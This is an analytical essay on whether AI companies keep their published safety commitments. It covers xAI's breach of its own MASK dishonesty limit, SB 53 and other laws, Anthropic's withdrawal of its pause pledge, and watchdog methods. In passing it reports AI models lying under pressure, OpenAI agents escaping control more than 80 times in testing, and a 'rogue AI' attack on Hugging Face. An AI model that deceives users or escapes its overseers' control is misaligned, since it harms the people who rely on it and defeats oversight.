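xAI chose a number, which left much less room for argument. The framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025 used a test named MASK to decide whether a model was honest enough to release. MASK has 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie and measure how often it states something it doesn't believe, as LLM Stats' *MASK* explains. xAI's criterion for deployment was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2", according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

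Six days later xAI issued the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. AI Lab Watch pointed out that this was well above the limit, and that xAI hadn't directly acknowledged breaking its own rule.

xAI's defence was already in the model card. It expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also considered the model less capable of dangerous work than Grok 4, its main model at the time. The first argument is weak. A coding agent runs commands as well as answering questions, so its deceptions may do more damage. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) itself acknowledges that the model's ability to use tools brings risks of misuse beyond those of conversation.

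The second argument might be a good reason to think the release was safe, but xAI's framework didn't make the limit depend on a model's other abilities. xAI could have added an exception for weaker models the week before. Its best defence is probably the framework's introduction, which describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize", but a limit that xAI could choose to ignore would constrain it very little.

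AI Lab Watch said that xAI had not replied to its criticism. The news site The Information reported on the case the following month in Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, which cited both the watchdog and the company's documents.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a dishonesty rate of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", evidently by mistake, since LLM Stats lists the model's honesty as 51%.) With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a result by about three percentage points in either direction, so the test can't reliably show whether the model was above or below the limit. xAI may also have trained the model until it scored just under the limit, but one result isn't enough to tell.

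Passing MASK would not have proved much anyway. AI Lab Watch argued that the test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. A model could also pass while lying 49% of the time under pressure, which most people would not find reassuring.

xAI has since replaced the framework twice. The version from xAI (2026), dated June, treats a tendency to deceive users as one of several "concerning propensities". The Future of Life Institute found that summer that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

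### Recording an alleged breach

As with dated pledges, a watchdog needs saved copies of every framework as it stood before the model came out. It should quote the exact clause and the text around it, since the OpenAI dispute depended on a phrase in the neighbouring column.

A watchdog should also name the document it is checking against, because a company could follow one of its policies and break another. OpenAI now has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

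Asking the company before publishing can change the accusation. The Midas Project learned about Google's extra tests only because it asked a second time. Narrow questions work best, such as which model a product runs on and when staff finished testing it. The watchdog should print the company's answer, or note that it gave none, near the top. Fortune had to do this after publishing its February story on OpenAI, when it moved the company's denial higher and changed the headline to show that OpenAI disputed the claim.

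Finally, the watchdog should grade how well the evidence supports the accusation. For the three original disputes, the grades might look like this.

| Release | Did the clause apply? | Did the company do what it required? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes, the limit covered deployment in general | No, by xAI's own figure | Broken |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Probably, though OpenAI disagrees | No, by OpenAI's own description of its monitoring | Probably broken |
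| Google's updated Deep Think | Probably, though "material" has no definition | Google says it ran extra tests, and outsiders can't check when | Not established |

The grades measure how certain it is that a company broke its policy, not how serious the breach is. xAI's breach is the clearest of the three, but it concerns a test of doubtful value. The clause OpenAI probably broke covers one of the more serious risks in its framework. A watchdog that reported only proven breaches would spend most of its time on companies that write precise rules.

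### When nobody can settle the wording

Before the model came out, no outside body had the authority to decide what OpenAI's clause meant. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Senior management can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. Employees can report violations, but OpenAI investigates them itself. The California attorney general's office, which enforces a state law that makes such frameworks binding, would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

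OpenAI had already released the model, so its interpretation stood by default. This is unfair to the public even if OpenAI was sincere. If a company can wait until after a release to explain what its rule meant, it has little reason to write the rule clearly.

The people who judge a model also know the consequences of an unwelcome finding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He was explaining why the company had since loosened the policy.

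Watchdogs could interpret an ambiguous commitment against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contract terms. If a watchdog announced this rule in advance, companies would have a reason to fix unclear clauses before a release. But the rule might also encourage them to promise less, and a company could ignore the verdict.

An independent auditor with access to a company's records could quickly settle most of the Google dispute by looking up which model Deep Think ran on and when staff tested it. The auditor would have struggled with OpenAI's clause, because its meaning was unclear even though the facts were mostly clear. Resolving that kind of dispute requires somebody who can define terms such as "long-range autonomy" for every company and rule on hard cases.

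Gallagher compares this with American accounting, where a non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for companies' accounts instead of the companies themselves. A federal regulator oversees the board, and auditors check each company's accounts against the rules. Without common standards, an auditor may only confirm that a company has followed its own undemanding policy. Gallagher also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which a government would set the outcomes it wants from AI companies, and licensed private bodies would compete to work out how to achieve them.

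Accountants had a long time to agree on what a profit is, but nobody yet has a robust test for long-range autonomy. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good argument against putting test scores into law, but a weaker one against a technical body that can revise its definitions every few months, as the companies already do with theirs.

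Some of the practical obstacles to auditing are shrinking. Companies don't want to hand over their model weights, and evaluators don't want companies to see test questions in advance. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that kept both private, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). After Google and AVERI approved the code, the encrypted questions and model weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Auditors can use this method to check a company's claims about how a model behaves, but to find out whether staff followed the company's procedures, they would still need to see internal records and talk to employees.

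Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors might get that kind of access. But the companies don't have to put their "minimum internal standards" in place until a month later, and each will write its own.

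## Attaching legal consequences to promises

A court could settle a dispute like the one over the clause in OpenAI's safety framework only if the promise has some legal force, and a statement on a company's website often has little.

A promise can gain legal force in several ways. Consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive the public, so a company that misdescribes its practices may break the law even if nothing obliged it to describe them. A regulator can settle a case in return for a signed undertaking, and then act if the company breaks it. A legislature can order companies to publish a policy and follow it, but let them decide most of what it says.

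Deception law is the broadest of these, but it suits false descriptions of current practice better than promises about future action. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it nationally, has to show that a claim would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie. If Tarn Telecom tells customers that it releases their location only under a court order, and its staff release it to any officer who asks, the claim is false. A promise to publish a report by 2028 is harder to challenge, because Tarn may have intended to keep it at the time.

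### Facebook's broken privacy promise

In December 2009 Facebook changed its website so that some information users had marked as private, such as their friend lists, became public. It had also told users that outside apps could see only the data they needed to work, when the apps could see nearly everything. That month privacy organisations led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the FTC. In November 2011 the agency accused Facebook of deceiving its users, and the two sides settled. The FTC issued the final order in August 2012.

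Facebook paid nothing at that stage, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. But the order forbade Facebook to misrepresent its privacy controls, and required it to get users' consent before overriding their settings and to have an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. If Facebook broke the order, the FTC could seek a fine.

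Facebook kept letting apps collect data about the friends of people who installed them, even when those friends had limited their posts to friends. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of users' data through one such app. The FTC investigated and in July 2019 announced a $5 billion penalty for breaking the 2012 order. That was about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient.

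The privacy groups' complaint came before the first case and raised several of the same points, so the groups can fairly claim to have helped start it. The press played a larger part in the second. The outside assessments did little to expose the problem. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook already knew by then that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data. An order to hire an assessor is much less useful if the assessor relies mostly on what the company tells it.

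The case took almost ten years from the change in settings to the penalty. AI companies would release many models in that time.

### What SB 53 requires

California shortened this process for AI safety frameworks by making them binding from the start. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

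The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its protections, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from models that staff use internally. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework and their results. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

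The law also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The defence covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

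Watchdogs get less help from the law's other provisions. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but those reports are exempt from public records requests. The office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The law protects safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not those who go to a newspaper or a watchdog.

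Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is small compared with the revenue of any company subject to the full set of duties.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the law's threshold | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
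| $350 billion, roughly that of Google's parent company in 2024 | 0.0003% | 90 seconds |

The company would need to commit a great many violations before its fines approached the 9% of revenue that Facebook paid.

Legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and added the good-faith defence. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee called the result "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

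### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it does so, but a company that refuses to sign the code must still satisfy the Act some other way. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

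### What followed the Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The group's second set of allegations, in September, depended much less on how a clause was interpreted. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet the law's requirements. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law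 with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published results for these models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it calls the foundation of its approach. Those results might answer the complaint on cyberattacks and weapons, which both frameworks cover, but not on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework leaves out. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires both the assessment and a published summary of its results. On the public evidence, this is a stronger case than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

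Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face and mainly under older laws. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful business practice, which the Unfair Competition Law forbids.

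There are probably two reasons for this choice. First, state officials had said that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blames this gap on Newsom's veto of his broader bill in 2024. Second, SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas Attorney General Rob Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. But the fines he is seeking are only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

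The suit nevertheless uses a watchdog's method. Bonta compares OpenAI's assurances about close monitoring and secure test environments with its conduct, and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. OpenAI responded in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

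The timing suggests that the attack, not the Midas Project, prompted the suit. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter within two weeks of the attack's disclosure. Nothing visible happened in the seven months after the Midas Project's first complaint, and California announced an investigation in early September, before the second. Bonta's staff may have found the group's work useful, but they haven't said so.

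The investigation did show that legal powers can uncover incidents a company has not disclosed. OpenAI acknowledged to the state that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A watchdog that relied on OpenAI's publications would have found about a third of them. A subpoena does not guarantee full answers, though. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his mostly with public information and redacted messages.

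Other officials are using deception law against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded warnings about its dangers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over harm from the chatbot. These cases mostly concern injuries to users, so they offer little evidence on whether a safety framework would count as a promise to consumers. California's suit comes much closer to testing that question.

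### Grading OpenAI against a signed agreement

OpenAI is also bound by an agreement that it negotiated. It began as a non-profit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose. State attorneys general oversee charities, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have challenged the plan. Under his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new corporation. Bonta said at the time that he had won concessions to prioritise safety and protect charitable assets.

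The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in this agreement and a parallel statement from Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. In its view, the most important is that the corporation's directors, when deciding on safety and security, may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone.

A signed agreement is a firmer standard than a pledge. OpenAI can revise its safety framework whenever it likes, as long as it explains the change, but it can't change an agreement with the state by itself. OpenAI also received something in return for the agreement, which makes it harder to present the terms as generosity. But because the promise is to the attorney general, a watchdog that finds a breach still has to persuade him to act, and he may be reluctant to admit that his own deal is failing.

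The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared in autumn 2026, a year after the deal. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, seems to have written it. The card refers to "our" letter to Bonta in May 2026, and EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced a letter that month asking him to reopen the deal. The coalition is therefore judging an agreement it already wanted to change.

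One of the card's checks shows what a signed agreement makes possible. The Foundation had a year to add a director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of 11. The card's verdict is that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent.

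The first half of that verdict is a finding about the agreement that anyone can verify from the date and the list of directors, while the second half is the coalition's opinion. If California wanted a mostly independent board, it could have asked for one. In the card, the coalition dismisses the appointment as closer to public relations than good governance because it came during the uproar over Hugging Face. But the Foundation had to appoint somebody by late October, so the agreement probably caused the appointment, though the uproar may have influenced whom it chose.

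On safety, the card follows the agreement's text less closely. The agreement requires the Foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources, and the card mainly cites other watchdogs who doubt that it has. The card also criticises OpenAI for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams over roughly two years. These are reasonable concerns, and closing the teams may well affect whether the committee has enough support, but they are not by themselves breaches of the agreement. The deals between OpenAI and companies in which Altman holds shares, which the card describes at length, are also a reasonable concern but not by themselves breaches. A separate column for the agreement's exact terms would let readers see how many OpenAI has kept.

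### Plans to strengthen the law

OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law, but in August 2025 its head of global affairs wrote to Newsom asking for nearly the opposite. As its title suggests, the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), sought to let companies satisfy California by following other governments' frameworks. OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53.

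A year later, and a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said the law should go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also includes a less flattering explanation from Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. He thinks the new duties could form a "moat" around established firms, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. OpenAI had warned Newsom about such costs the year before.

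Kimura accepts that the rules might still be necessary. His objection is also weaker if the new duties apply only above the $500 million threshold, which spares most small companies. OpenAI also has a simpler motive. It said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and having already accepted those burdens, it has good reason to want its rivals to bear them too.

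In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how California should implement SB 53. The review defends the law's basic approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be obsolete, so the state should let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it. According to the review, California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research. Since work on the review began, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

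Eight days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations under which the state, instead of each company, would write the minimum standards. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and use. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. None of this is law yet, but California has already passed two related bills, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a public register of AI auditors.

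### Whether binding promises become smaller

Watchdogs could become much more important when promises have legal force. Before SB 53, a company that broke its safety framework risked bad publicity. Now the same breach can violate state law, and a group that compares the framework with a model's safety report is doing the first part of a prosecutor's work. A small non-profit can make this comparison without a subpoena, and the attorney general can then demand records the non-profit couldn't get.

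The objection is that the law punishes companies for promising too much. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan and Forlini that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. If a similar law covered telephone companies, Tarn Telecom could face a fine for each of its three broken promises, while Fell Mobile, which kept its two easy promises, would face none. Tarn's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next year.

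SB 53 limits this a little. A large developer can't avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing, as Mistral and Z.ai have done with the Seoul pledge, and it must publicly justify any material weakening of its commitments. But it only has to describe its approach to each of the ten subjects, and the approach can be weak.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal compliance, which could let them keep their more ambitious promises in documents the law is less likely to reach. Yet OpenAI's compliance document is broader than its older framework in some respects. It covers loss of control as a separate category and applies to much smaller disasters. It was also specific enough for the Midas Project to notice that the tiers were missing. Public universities now have fewer restrictive speech codes than private ones, but their legal duty can't fully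 explain the difference.

A $1 million fine is probably too small to make a company with billions in revenue drop a useful promise or delay a valuable model. Lawyers may worry more about a suit like Bonta's, which could bring court orders and expose internal records. If legislators raise the fines but still let companies write all the rules, companies will be more tempted to promise less. A minimum standard set by the state would remove much of that temptation, because a company could no longer escape a basic duty by leaving it out of its framework. Companies would still have some reason not to promise more than the minimum, so legislators might reserve the largest fines for breaching the state's standard and for lying about compliance.

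## When institutions weaken the promise, withdraw or retaliate

Legal risk is only one reason for a company to promise less. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped the best-known promise in its safety framework on 24 February 2026. It had promised to stop training more powerful models if its protections for them weren't ready.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published the framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic and its critics now describe the old wording differently, so a watchdog has to read the original to judge how much the company gave up.

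The last version before the change was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, which matched levels of ability with levels of protection. If a model in training became as capable as another model that needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would "pause training" until it had that security. It would also withdraw any released model it couldn't make safe enough and delete any weights it couldn't protect.

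A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another company was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures "unilaterally".

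| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training when security isn't ready | Pause until it is | Delay only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its close rivals have strong protections that it can't yet match |
| Protecting weights from theft by foreign states | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Models that could do a junior researcher's job | Make a case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | No threshold at this level |
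| Protections already in place | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |

The two conditions for a delay apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A single careless competitor close behind would free Anthropic from having to delay under either condition, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and its rivals would not all have strong protections.

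In exchange, Anthropic offered a new Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models that only its staff use, and a new public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". By 2 April it had announced that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention, which outsiders can't read. Williams and Freund welcome both additions but point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. At first the policy required outside review only when a report both covered a model above the two-years-in-one threshold and left out a lot. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy, request a review, though that review may be private.

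### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". According to Futurism, he did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The company would probably then have had to protect its weights from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had little reason to work hard towards the goal. They could try long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline never came.

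He also thinks a lone pause would persuade nobody. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the risk from a model's help with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in this "grey zone" might seem to be raising a false alarm.

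Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he isn't a neutral judge, but part of his account favours the old policy. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, because busy teams across the company had to cooperate to meet the public goal. He thinks promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

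His complaint that the old policy put pressure on staff to find their models harmless also has some support in the company's records. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The rewrite then removed that threshold. Crossing it wouldn't have forced a pause, which weakens a sceptic's suspicion that Anthropic removed it because the company was about to cross it. Anthropic already had the required security, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

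### Had Anthropic promised?

Karnofsky calls the old pledges "implied unilateral commitments" and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression they gave. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that his own writing had always mentioned escape clauses.

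The texts support the critics' view that Anthropic made a promise. Its October 2024 change log described "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, so the promise was explicit, not just "implied". But Anthropic's 2026 policy overstates that promise by describing the old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. A footnote in the old policy included an exception, which Anthropic hadn't used, that took other developers into account.

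Williams and Freund note that the exception in the 2023 version mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in its second version. A watchdog that noticed only the 2026 rewrite would have missed this earlier weakening.

Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when it needed to. Karnofsky thinks this would have taught other companies that they could drop such commitments without causing alarm once they became inconvenient. It would also have left staff with two incompatible plans. Williams and Freund add that it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. But the exception would have required Anthropic to admit publicly how serious the risk had become. The new policy keeps part of that duty. If Anthropic decides to go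 ahead because competitors are just as dangerous, a Risk Report must explain the decision.

Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "Withdrew" is more accurate, because no model is known to have triggered the promised pause before Anthropic removed it. A watchdog should care about the difference, even if people who relied on the promise may not, because a company that breaks a rule while claiming to follow it misleads people in a way that an open withdrawal does not.

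### The document for the lawyers

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. She says it defines risk levels but attaches no binding protections to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies.

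In its 2026 policy, Anthropic confirms that it will meet legal requirements "through separate documents" where they differ from its own priorities. The law covers much smaller disasters than the policy, which is about threats to human existence or the stability of the world. Anthropic reasonably argues that combining the two could distract staff from the worst dangers.

But the separation also protects the company. If only the compliance document counts under SB 53, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without publishing the justification the law requires for material changes. Anthropic explained the change at length anyway, but another company might not.

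### Three more loosened pledges

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause, and that some companies had made theirs depend on what competitors did. One of its reviewers called this moving the goalposts.

The finding groups together retreats of different sizes. In April 2025 OpenAI weakened its pledge but didn't void it. It allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has to announce any adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also retained its promise to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's pledge was never absolute, since its first framework, in May 2024, let it take other precautions instead of stopping. The institute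 asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats, but doesn't raise the subject in its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta.

These retreats had little visible effect on the grades. Anthropic got a C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and it kept the highest grade for safety frameworks. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The Index measures many other things, so the reviewers may still have considered the retreats. But someone who looked only at the grades would not know that Anthropic had withdrawn its central promise.

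### A delay nobody had required

In February, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulators' help, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

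A six-week pause is a real competitive setback if, as Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, but if investors refused to tolerate any delay for safety, one would expect the shares to fall. Kaplan's argument that stopping alone would help nobody also looks weaker now that his own company has briefly tried it.

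The delay doesn't replace the promise in the 2025 policy, under which Anthropic would have had to establish that its security was sufficient before it resumed training. Now it can resume when it likes, and outsiders have only its word that training would otherwise have started in November. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its specific commitments don't apply. A watchdog can't find a company in breach of a promise to consider something, but it can ask in January what security Anthropic has added and whether training has begun.

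### Leaving the Corporate Equality Index

Anthropic left a text for its critics to mark. A company that stops answering a watchdog's survey may leave nothing.

The Human Rights Campaign, which advocates for gay, bisexual and transgender Americans, has scored employers in its Corporate Equality Index since 2002. Companies fill in a survey on matters such as their anti-discrimination rules, health benefits and public support for the cause. The group then scores each company out of 100.

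Only 131 of the Fortune 500, the American companies with the highest revenue, took part in the 2026 edition, down from 377 the year before. Total participation stayed near 1,450, so the number of participants outside the Fortune 500 must have risen from about 1,070 to about 1,320. The Campaign could truthfully report steady participation even though it had lost nearly two-thirds of its Fortune 500 participants.

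The companies had come under pressure from an activist and from the federal government. In the summer of 2024 Robby Starbuck, a conservative, began publicising individual companies' diversity programmes to their customers. Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, said that it had disappointed customers and would stop sending data to the Campaign. Ford and Lowe's followed. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes, and a false certificate could expose them to heavy damages. Most of the fall came after that order, which suggests that federal pressure mattered more than Starbuck. But some companies may already have sent in their 2025 surveys when he targeted them, so the timing may understate his influence.

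Critics call the index coercion. They complain that the Campaign kept raising its requirements, so that a company had to adopt new positions to keep a perfect score, and that it punished companies that did not conform. In 2023 it suspended the score of Anheuser-Busch, the brewer of Bud Light, over the company's response to a boycott of its work with a transgender influencer. "Coercion" is a strong word for a survey that companies could decline, as hundreds then did. But the critics are right that the Campaign was applying its own standard, including on public advocacy, and a company could treat its gay staff well without sharing all of the Campaign's aims.

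The Campaign says that the underlying policies held. This is plausible for the basic rules, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that federal law forbids employers to fire people for being gay or transgender. Companies would have had to keep those rules even if the index had never existed. The claim is harder to believe for everything the index covered. Tractor Supply also cut its diversity jobs and stopped sponsoring Pride festivals. The Campaign can no longer check the details of a company's health plan by asking if the company has stopped taking part.

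The exits also change what the older scores mean. A high score showed that a company had good policies on paper and wanted the Campaign's approval, but nobody could tell how much each mattered until that approval became a liability. If a company left the index but kept its policies, its score had overstated only its desire for approval. If it cut the policies too, the score had probably measured policies that depended on outside pressure.

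### OpenAI's subpoenas

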